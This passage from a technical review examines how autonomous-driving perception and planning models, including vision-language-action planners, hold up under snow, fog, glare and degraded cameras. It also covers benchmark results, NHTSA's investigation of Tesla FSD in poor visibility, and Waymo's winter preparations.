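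After training on normal weather, rain and sleet, RTNH scored 61.9 in light snow and 31.6 in heavy snow using radar alone. The fair-weather detector in the 2024 study scored much lower, at 18.3 and 11.0, although the two studies score different areas of road. The rain and sleet recordings were made with wet or icy sensors and on Gangwon roads, so the improvement could come from training on either. In heavy snow, which was not in the training data, L4DR's footprint score is only 0.1 points above RTNH's. Its 3D score is about twice as high (21.9 against 11.1), so in this comparison lidar seems to help more with the height and vertical position of the boxes than with finding the cars.

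Hamilton and Heckman report more encouraging results for radar. They trained a model to describe radar scenes in words and left fog and light snow out of the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.44 in every condition, while a camera version fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. But the training data included rain, sleet and heavy snow. The score also measures only whether the model names the right kinds of object, not where they are, and the radar model's distance estimates were off by 11 to 17 m on average. Hamilton and Heckman caution that each weather result comes from one recording.

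Li and colleagues aim to make lidar features from snowy scenes resemble those from normal weather. Their module adjusts the features in three steps, guided by the radar. During training, a detector trained only on normal weather checks that objects remain recognisable, and a classifier checks that the features resemble those from normal weather. After training on normal weather and light snow, the system scored 37.9 in real heavy snow, against L4DR's 30.6. In the heaviest simulated snow it scored slightly below L4DR (32.8 against 34.2), which Li and colleagues attribute to how little lidar data is left to repair. Running the module on every frame raises the processing time from 30 to 71 ms.

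## Driving models with language components under degraded cameras

The Estonian and Israeli driving networks turned sensor data directly into steering. Many newer planners do this with a vision–language model, a large network pretrained on images and text. Adding an output for actions, such as a path for the car, makes it a vision–language–action model (VLA). Developers hope that broad pretraining will help in scenes that driving recordings lack, as foundation-model features did in the simulated winter drives. Most of these planners lose only a few points on average when images are degraded, but some rely on their cameras less than expected.

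### From an image to a planned path

In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one test program for ten families of driving models with language components and one planner without a language model. ReCogDrive, one of the strongest, receives a single front image, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's own measured motion (the ego state). A vision–language model with 2.1 billion parameters turns the image and command into features. A planner with 34 million parameters starts from a random path and refines it in a few steps into eight positions covering the next 4 seconds.

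Other families differ mainly in the last stage. AutoVLA takes four frames from each of three cameras and produces its path as a sequence of discrete action tokens, much as a chatbot produces words. WAM-Flow refines all parts of the path in parallel.

Fu and colleagues ran their corruption tests mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. The test set has 12,146 scenes from 136 recordings. For each scene the model plans one path, which receives a PDM Score (PDMS) from 0 to 100:

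PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

All terms run from 0 to 1. NC falls to 0 if the plan causes a collision, and DAC falls to 0 if the plan leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time margin before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan with an EP of 0.8 scores 100 · (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 92. The same plan would score 0 if it left the drivable area, even slightly.

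Small differences between plans can therefore have large effects on the score. In one scene, Fu and colleagues sampled six plans that stayed within half a metre of each other. Two scored about 87 and the other four scored 0. Some papers report the best of several sampled plans, chosen using the correct answer, which adds 0.9 to 1.3 points for most of the planners tested. That is more than the 0.83-point gap between the best and fifth-best earlier models, so Fu and colleagues score only one plan per scene.

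NAVSIM's main limitation is that every other road user follows its recorded path, whatever the car does. The car's plan doesn't change the next camera image either, so a small steering error can't build up over a drive as it could on the Estonian rally track.

### Scores under blur, darkness and weather

The nine artificial corruptions include Gaussian blur, halved brightness, horizontal motion blur, strong JPEG compression and noise. Fog, rain, snow and overexposure make up an additional set. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C. For each corruption k, the drop is

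D_k = PDMS_clean − PDMS_k,

computed on the same scenes. The table gives PDMS for one version of each main planner, after reinforcement learning where a model has such a stage. The numbers 2B and 8B stand for roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters in the language model.

| Planner | Clean | Blur | Half brightness | Compression | Noise | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
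| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.7 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| NoRD | 85.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 |

The released ReCogDrive-2B, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA lost 1.9, 2.3 and 7.2 points respectively, averaged over blur and dimming. These losses are small compared with the two thirds of its score that Faster R-CNN lost on Cityscapes-C. However, the corruptions here are mostly milder, and a path can stay acceptable even when a detector would miss several parked cars.

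Snow changes the order of the planners considerably. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models on clean images and again in snow, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 55 possible pairs, 38 kept their order and 17 reversed it, so

τ = (38 − 17) / 55 ≈ 0.38.

OneVL rose from seventh place to second, while AutoVLA fell from sixth to last. Under noise, τ was 0.85, so clean scores predict performance much better there.

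The τ for snow depends heavily on two models, AutoVLA and WAM-Flow, which account for 9 of the 17 reversals. Without them, it would be 0.56. Several of the 11 models are also versions of the same planner, such as ReCogDrive before and after reinforcement learning. The result shows that a good clean score doesn't guarantee a good score in snow, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the clean ranking would mislead a buyer choosing between unrelated designs.

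### Training on blurred and dimmed images

Earlier robustness benchmarks for planners mostly tested models that were already trained. DriveDegrade, by Haohua Que and Handong Yao, measures how much image degradation camera-only planners tolerate. Fu and colleagues used its most damaging kinds of corruption to guide their own tests. They also retrained planners, which let them change one part of the training at a time.

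Two versions of the ReCogDrive-2B planner were first trained to imitate human drivers, with the language model left unchanged. One was trained only on clean images, and the other on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Blur and dimming lowered the second version's score by 0.38 points, compared with 2.20 for the first. The second version also did just as well on clean images (86.8 against 86.7).

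Testing used the same two corruptions as training, at the same strengths. On motion blur, compression and noise, which were new to the planner, the average drop shrank by 0.61 points in the one training run that Fu and colleagues analysed in detail. Almost all of this improvement was on motion blur. Training on Gaussian blur helped with motion blur, which earlier image-classification experiments had given little reason to expect, but hardly helped with compression or noise.

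Training on corrupted images also did little for performance in snow. After reinforcement learning, the planner trained on corrupted images scored 86.0 in snow, and the one trained on clean images scored 85.7.

The method works on AutoVLA as well as ReCogDrive, reducing AutoVLA's average drop under blur and dimming by 1.3 points without lowering its clean score. Engineers can therefore protect a planner with little overhead, but only against degradations they anticipate.

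### Model size and reinforcement learning

ReCogDrive also lost less under blur with a larger language model. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the 8B and 2B versions had about the same clean score, but the 8B version's drop under blur was 1.9 points smaller. Fu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the two planners also started from different checkpoints. Size can't be the only factor, since AutoVLA has a larger language model than ReCogDrive-2B but lost far more.

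Reinforcement learning trains the planner on its own score instead of on human paths. For each scene, the method used here samples eight plans and gives plan i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is its reward, based on the PDMS, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes plans with positive advantages more likely. If four plans earn 90 and four earn 0, for example, the advantages are +1 and −1.

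This raised ReCogDrive-2B's clean score by 4 to 5 points, and more than half of the gain came from plans that had scored 0. It had no consistent effect on robustness. The average drop under blur and dimming shrank by 1.0 point for Qwen-Drive, grew by 0.6 for NoRD and stayed about the same for ReCogDrive.

For the planner already trained on corrupted images, reinforcement learning on clean images undid part of the benefit:

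| Training of the ReCogDrive-type planner | Clean PDMS | Drop, blur and dimming | Drop, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on clean images | 86.7 | 2.20 | – |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 91.0 | 2.42 | 1.77 |
| Imitation with corrupted images | 86.8 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 91.1 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Imitation on clean images, then reinforcement learning with corrupted images | 90.5 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
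| DriveBase+ (8B, adapted language model) | 91.3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

On blurred images, the planner made slightly more progress after reinforcement learning, but it caused more collisions and kept smaller time margins. Training with a reward computed on clean images had apparently led it to keep moving forward even when the image was too blurred to justify doing so.

Fu and colleagues conclude that training for robustness works best before reinforcement learning, but their results support this only with a qualification. The method in the fifth row shows the planner both clean and corrupted images during reinforcement learning and trains it to repeat its best clean-image plan when the image is corrupted. It had the smallest drop in score under blur and dimming without any earlier training on corrupted images, but it scored 0.5 points lower on clean images. The main advantage of early training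 is therefore that it preserves the full clean-image score.

For DriveBase+, its final model, the group also trained the language model on corrupted images. This helped most under heavier blur and darkness, where it reduced the drop by a further 0.6 points. Training the language model on clean images alone made the drop larger, so the benefit comes from the corrupted images rather than longer training. DriveBase+ still lost more than 5 points in artificial snow.

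### Planners that make little use of their cameras

A planner can be insensitive to bad images because it still recognises the scene or because it makes little use of images. To tell these apart, Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey. DriveBase+'s score fell from 91.3 to 53.0. The model can therefore earn more than half of its score without seeing the road, because in many scenes a car can safely keep moving roughly as before for 4 seconds.

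A small drop under image corruption can be misleading, because a planner that makes little use of its images is less affected when they degrade. Before reinforcement learning, NoRD lost only 0.3 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, the smallest drop of any model in the comparison. But it also lost only 18.6 points with grey images, against 43 to 50 for AutoVLA and the 2B planner trained on corrupted images, and its clean score was low, at 76.6. After reinforcement learning, NoRD scored 9 points higher on clean images and relied on the camera much more, and its average drop under the three corruptions rose to 0.8 points.

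A fairer measure is each model's drop as a share of the points it loses when given grey images. DriveBase+ loses 0.3 points under blur and dimming, less than 1% of the 38 it loses with grey images. NoRD before reinforcement learning loses 1.3 of 18.6, or 7%. In snow, AutoVLA loses at least two thirds of what it would lose with no view.

The problem predates language-based planners. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes a small network that receives no images, only the car's own motion data. On nuScenes, it matched leading camera-based planners on the standard measures of collision rate and L2 error (the distance between the planned path and the human driver's). According to Fu and colleagues' summary of earlier research, some camera-based planners also performed almost as well when researchers blanked their cameras.

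To see why this is possible, suppose a plan keeps the car's current speed while the human driver accelerates gently, at 0.25 m/s². The planned position is then off by ½ · 0.25 · t², which is 0.13 m after 1 second, 0.50 m after 2 and 1.13 m after 3. The average, 0.58 m, is close to the 0.59 m average error of BridgeAD, a recent camera-based planner, on nuScenes.

BridgeAD does depend on its cameras. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), which introduces the model, blank images raised its error to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front view, the error was 0.68 m. A planner can therefore score well on clean images whether or not it uses its cameras, and only a test with blank images shows whether it does.

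The difference also appears in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of routes in the CARLA simulator. BridgeAD had a driving score of 50 out of 100 and completed 23% of routes successfully, while AD-MLP, a planner based on the car's motion data, scored 18 and completed none.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares language-based planners with older ones on its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, which corrupts nuScenes recordings with darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. The language-based planners were more robust to most of these corruptions. But at least one of them also received the car's path over the previous 2 seconds, so some of that robustness may come from the path history rather than better image recognition.

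RoboDriveBench also corrupts the text that a language-based planner receives, using five kinds of corruption, including wrong characters, missing words, passengers' conversation and deliberate attacks. The planners were much more vulnerable to corrupted text than to degraded images. Conventional planners have no text input, so adding a language model introduces this risk.

Sometimes a language model produces text that doesn't contain a usable path. Older metrics simply leave such cases out. Liao and colleagues instead use

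MCL2 = (L2 error when corrupted / L2 error when clean) · (1 + invalid plans / all plans).

If a tenth of the plans are invalid, the measured error rises by 10%. This is better than ignoring invalid plans, but a car that has no plan a tenth of the time gets the same penalty as a car whose paths are all 10% less accurate.

### Unsafe plans behind a small average

A drop of 0.38 in average PDMS could mean that every plan makes about 1% less progress, which would hardly matter, or that about 53 of the 12,146 plans fell from a score of 87 to 0 because the car would hit something or leave the road. A good average includes some failures even on clean images, where 3.3% of the plans that Fu and colleagues sampled from DriveBase+ scored 0, about half of them because of a collision.

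In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested whether degraded images cause this kind of rare but serious failure. They chose 691 nuScenes scenes with a car, pedestrian or cyclist on the path ahead, and simulated dirt on the lens that covered about a third of the front image. In one version the dirt hid the road user, and in the other it covered an equal area at the same height but off to one side. They then checked each plan for collisions with the road user's recorded positions.

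AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of scenes with clean images, 16.9% with the dirt to one side and 20.9% with the dirt over the road user. Hiding the road user added collisions in 39 scenes and removed them in 6. In most of these 39, the plan was longer than before, by 5.4 m on average, so the car would have sped up or braked less towards someone it could no longer detect. Across all scenes, though, the plans' average distance from the human path grew by only 8 cm, so a benchmark that reported this distance alone would have found almost no effect.

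Qwen-Drive planned lower speeds when dirt hid the road user, and its daytime collision rate hardly changed. But in real night recordings, its collision rate was 9 points higher with dirt over the road user than with dirt to one side.

In Guo and Song's test, fog also raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points, although Qwen-Drive had the smallest average weather loss in Fu and colleagues' comparison. The two results can both be correct because the tests used different datasets and fog settings, and every scene in Guo and Song's test has a hazard ahead. The fog result is less certain than the dirt result because fog didn't significantly raise either planner's collision rate on a second set of 599 scenes.

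Recent clean images largely protected AutoVLA. Its collision rate rose to 20.9% when strong glare covered the road user in all four frames, but was 16.6% when only the latest frame had glare. Guo and Song therefore tried replacing degraded parts of an image with the last clean view. On the second set of scenes, when dirt covered the road user, their best version lowered the collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5% for AutoVLA and from 13.4% to 7.3% for Qwen-Drive. Two general image-restoration networks didn't help AutoVLA, because the degraded frame contains no trace of the hidden road user.

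The clean view in these tests was 2 seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 m in that time, and someone who has just stepped into the road may not be in the old image. Guo and Song have not yet tested the method in closed loop, where a planner would have to act on outdated views repeatedly.

### From image errors to driving errors

If perception scores predicted driving performance, researchers could skip driving tests, which take more resources. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied the same corruptions to SegFormer, a perception component that labelled pixels in rendered street scenes, and to complete driving systems. For the complete systems, they trained DAVE-2, a small network that outputs steering and throttle, in two simulators. They tested each corruption at five strengths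 on ten roads, so a success rate covers 50 drives.

| Corruption | Pixel labelling (IoU) | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise harmed pixel labelling the most but had almost no effect on driving. Snow barely affected the labels, but in the Udacity simulator it made the car leave the road in 35 of 50 drives. In the Donkey Car simulator, snow was nearly harmless, and changes in contrast caused problems instead. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the simulators' physics, because Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car doesn't.

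The comparison shows that testers can't assume a corruption that is harmless in one task is harmless in another. It doesn't show how a particular labelling error affects a manoeuvre, because DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's labels and the two networks were given different images.

Further training on corrupted images raised driving success in simulated snow from 35% to 78% and in fog from 14% to 57%, on a new set of roads. Success in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%. The extra training included new roads, and the study did not compare the network with one trained on uncorrupted images of the same roads, so part of the gain probably comes from the added roads.

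How a perception error affects driving also depends on its type. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, from the University of Waterloo, compares two planners that have their own detection stage. When the cameras fail, UniAD detects nothing, while ST-P3 detects objects that aren't there. A planner may drive on if it receives no objects, or brake for no reason if it receives false ones. Researchers often miss such effects because they usually test learned planners with perfect information about the surroundings, as Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) point out in *EMPERROR*.

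Closed-loop tests cover the whole chain. Guo and Song describe Bench2Drive-Robust (2026) as such a test, with failing camera streams, errors in the car's measured motion and delayed commands. Delay is a particular concern with large models. In *SWIFT* (2026), another driving system scored 76 on Bench2Drive with a delay of 100 ms, 50 with 500 ms and 11 with 1 second. Both sizes of ReCogDrive take about 600 ms per image on a data-centre processor, and OneVL takes 4 seconds. The loss might be smaller for these planners, because a car can keep following its last planned path while it waits, whereas the car in the delay test held its last steering and throttle commands. NAVSIM's score doesn't account for delay.

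Adapting a planner during use may recover some performance. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that adaptation raised the driving scores of all five models tested under heavy noise, but the test used only ten routes. For models with several settings, the paper reports the setting that scored best after adaptation, so the gains are larger than an engineer should expect.

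*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives an example of a difference in robustness that testing in good conditions did not reveal. A driving model and a fine-tuned version of it each completed all three runs in normal conditions, with similar steering accuracy. On wet ground and with mud, sun or raindrops, the original failed 11 of 12 runs by colliding, oversteering or leaving the road, while the fine-tuned version completed all 12.

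## Tesla's camera-based driving in poor visibility

In the lens-dirt tests, AutoVLA often sped up towards road users it could no longer detect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, is now examining a similar failure by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on public roads. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

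### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of Teslas crashing in reduced visibility with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

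On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, the suspected problem was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. It is now the narrower failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A car that recognised fog, gave an early warning and still crashed would fit only the 2024 description.

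NHTSA has not concluded that the cars are defective, and refers to an "alleged defect" in its letters. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, again with late or missing alerts. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

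Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

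An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, and asked, among other things, whether Tesla intends to file a recall for its software changes. The investigation was apparently still open in early December, with no recall over visibility.

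### From an impaired camera to a braking car

In its July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes for each of four steps: recognising an obscured view after it first appears, deciding whether to stay engaged, alerting the driver and handing over control.

Poor visibility is hard to recognize because a degraded image may look like an ordinary one. Fog thickens gradually, so each frame differs little from the last. Glare may cover only the patch of the image that contains the car ahead, and a washed-out patch has as few edges as an empty stretch of bright road. The ACDC and DRIVE-C tests showed that neither a perception model's own confidence nor a separate model that estimates camera health can yet reliably indicate when an image is degraded.

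Engineers must choose how much evidence should trigger a poor-visibility alarm. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100, and drivers would trust the alarms more, but it might also miss 30 of the 100 dangerous minutes instead of 5. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the real counts, its thresholds, and any changes it made to reduce false braking.

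In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so drivers must now look at the screen to notice it. In its letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on safety. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much of FSD. In one, a driver asked on X whether they could text while using FSD, and Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

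Even an attentive driver needs time. A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay t and then slows at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop. If d is longer than the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible, the car hits a stationary obstacle. The table gives the highest safe speeds for braking at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. It assumes a delay of 2 seconds for a driver who has to react to a warning and 0.5 seconds for a car that brakes by itself.

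| Visibility | Driver reacts to a warning | Car brakes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 89 km/h | 114 km/h |
| 50 m | 55 km/h | 78 km/h |
| 25 m | 33 km/h | 52 km/h |

A car that enters a dust cloud at 110 km/h with 50 m of visibility is going too fast for a warning to prevent a collision once an obstacle appears. The system therefore has to detect the dust and slow down before there is anything to brake for. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written summary of public information, reports that FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed control for bad weather. As evidence of an improvement, it cites an owner's account of driving in fog, which Musk endorsed.

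### Cameras alone or more sensors

*Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), a report by the Detroit radio station WJR, describes Tesla's camera-only design as a bet on lower costs, which would make large fleets more affordable. A large fleet also helps with training. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, and argues that this lets FSD react safely to situations "no matter how rare".

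Musk also argues that sensors can contradict each other. According to 试驾备忘录, he considers the resulting ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

Tesla also claims that "direct photon counting", which it announced on an earnings call in April 2025, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, records this claim. Direct photon counting presumably means that the network uses the sensor's raw counts instead of a picture processed for viewing. Raw counts preserve detail that image processing can discard. But a pixel that has reached its maximum count no longer registers differences in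 brightness, so the method can help only if the exposure is short enough to prevent this. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

Some of the criticism comes from inside Tesla. 快科技, drawing on the news site Electrek, repeats earlier reports that engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. Musk also reportedly wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but no satisfactory radar was available. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Its contents are not public, so despite the suggestive title, it isn't yet evidence that Tesla knew of a danger.

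Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, whose robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar, argues that camera-only systems have "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", meaning that more data and training eventually stop making them safer. The carmaker Rivian says a lidar costs "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. Potter reports both statements in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Waymo and Rivian compete with Tesla, and all three companies have a commercial interest in whether self-driving cars need lidar.

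The fusion experiments partly support Musk's point about conflicting sensors, because a bad input sometimes made a combined detector worse. But the harmful input in those cases was the camera, and giving unreliable images less weight removed nearly all of the loss in one of the tests. It therefore seems that engineers can reduce conflict between sensors without removing any of them.

The crash conditions favour radar more clearly than lidar. According to the weather survey's ratings, fog and strong light barely affect radar, but fog impairs lidar as badly as cameras. Radar is also well suited to tracking a vehicle ahead, which FSD failed to do in several crashes. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published the details needed to determine whether radar would have prevented any of them.

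### Night limits on the driverless service

A driverless car can't hand over control, so the operator has to limit where and when it drives. Tesla opened its Robotaxi service to invited riders in Austin in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight, and later began closing at 10 p.m. By September 2026 the same hours applied in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, expected round-the-clock service "next month or so", once another part of version 15 was ready.

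On 3 October Musk instead announced an extension in Austin to 11 p.m., saying the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets, "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The closing time had moved to midnight by 17 October, according to *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026), and to 1 a.m. by 23 October, in time for the Formula 1 race, according to *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026). Tesla has not published test results that would explain why hours that were too risky at the start of the month became acceptable by the end.

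A closing time also limits driving in the dark only roughly. The sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m. in early October, so the cars were already driving in the dark for almost three hours a night before the first extension. A closing time reduces how often a car meets an animal it can't see, but such encounters can still happen.

Musk maintains that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when AI does the photon count. If each pixel collects 100 photons from tarmac or 110 from a kitten, shot noise alone varies each count by about 10, so a single pixel can't reveal the kitten. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 1, and the difference of 10 stands out. At twice the distance, the kitten fills only a quarter as many pixels, so averaging removes less noise. Real tarmac also has lighter and darker patches, which collecting more photons does not remove. Musk's claim is therefore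 reasonable at short range, but the car needs to detect the animal while it can still stop.

Lidar supplies its own light, but it does not guarantee that a car will avoid animals at night. IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) mentions a lidar-equipped Waymo that killed a cat late one night in 2025. It also mentions a Tesla robotaxi that hit a dog in September 2025, though the dog ran off, apparently unhurt.

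NHTSA's investigation overlaps less with the problem of detecting pets than Potter claims. The July letter covers FSD under a driver's supervision and defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. It gives darkness as an example of a condition that headlights may clear, so a kitten that the headlights illuminate but the model misses would probably fall outside the definition.

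### Plans for snow

Tesla's six robotaxi cities rarely see snow. In November 2026, WJR reported Tesla robotaxis on the streets of Detroit but gave no date for a public service. Winter there will be a much harder test. Tesla has already written on X, under a video filmed by a driver, that supervised FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked whether the claim is accurate and consistent with the system's test results.

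Detecting degraded camera visibility would solve only part of the winter problem. A detector that looks for blur or haze could respond to falling snow or slush on the lens, but it would not flag a sharp image of a snow-covered road. The car would need another way to recognise that the scene differs from its training data. NHTSA's questions focus on glare, fog and dust, and Tesla has published no figures on how its models perform on snow-covered roads.

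### Crashes without mileage

The nine crashes are good evidence of how FSD can fail. They do not show how often it fails, because that requires a rate:

crash rate = crashes in poor visibility / miles driven by FSD in poor visibility.

If FSD had covered a billion miles in the period, 1% of them in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean 0.9 crashes per million poor-visibility miles. If only 0.1% were in poor visibility, the rate would be 9 per million. To judge either figure, we would also need the crash rate for human drivers in the same fog and glare.

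The count is uncertain. It could rise to 15 if NHTSA adds the six newer incidents. Tesla has also told the agency that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the agency was running a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting.

NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. Even with a complete answer, the miles driven in poor visibility would have to be estimated, perhaps by matching the cars' positions with weather records. That might work for fog, but brief glare from a low sun would be much harder to reconstruct.

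Crash reports also omit cases in which FSD warned the driver in time to take over and avoid a crash. Nine failures could come from ten dangerous encounters or from ten thousand, so they don't show how often the detection works. Tesla could estimate that from recordings of drives that ended safely, including those with no alert.

The driverless service, by contrast, has few miles and few crashes. By July 2026, according to IT之家, Tesla had counted more than 380,000 robotaxi miles without a major crash caused by the car. If such crashes occur at random, zero in 380,000 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3 / 380,000, or one every 127,000 miles. The total has probably grown quickly since then, because NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October. But the miles counted by July all came from Texas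 and Florida, so they provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

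## Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its service in warm cities such as Phoenix and is now expanding to places with long winters. Its cars use cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's use only cameras. On 1 September 2026, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, where snow is common from autumn to spring. Its published crash figures end in June 2026, so they don't include those rides. Most public information about how its cars handle snow comes from Waymo.

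### Collecting winter data

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, a company post from October 2025, reports that Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company wanted varied conditions because snow may fall as a light dusting or a whiteout, and may leave a road icy, slushy, ploughed or marked only by tyre tracks.

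This is far more data than academic researchers have. At 30 km/h and ten frames a second, 50,000 miles would produce nearly 100 million frames, while the Canadian snow dataset CADC has 7,000. But most of Waymo's frames would be nearly identical to the ones before and after them, and few are likely to have hand-drawn labels. The snowy miles were also less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo mentioned in the same post.

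Waymo did not break down its snowy miles by type of snow or road, so outsiders can't tell how many resembled a ride through central Denver and how many were on country roads, which have fewer pedestrians and parked cars.

### Keeping the sensors clear

During the K-Radar recordings in South Korea, heavy snow covered the front camera, lidar and radar within five minutes. Snow builds up this fast because the car drives into it. As a rough estimate, snow that settles at 1 cm an hour brings about 1 kg of water per square metre each hour to flat ground, but an upright sensor window meets about 15 times as much if the flakes fall at 1 m/s and the car drives at 15 m/s. Melting all the snow that hits a window 10 cm square would take about 14 watts. An electric car can easily supply that for a dozen or more sensors, but slush thrown up by other vehicles is heavier and leaves dirt behind when it melts.

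Waymo uses heating elements and automatic cleaning, which it says keep the sensors clear enough that a car need not pull over. Gordon (2026), in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?*, mentions customised wipers and an imaging radar. The Denver cars are a new model, the Ojai, with 13 cameras, lidar and radar. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, says the model has "enhanced cleaning mechanisms" for snow.

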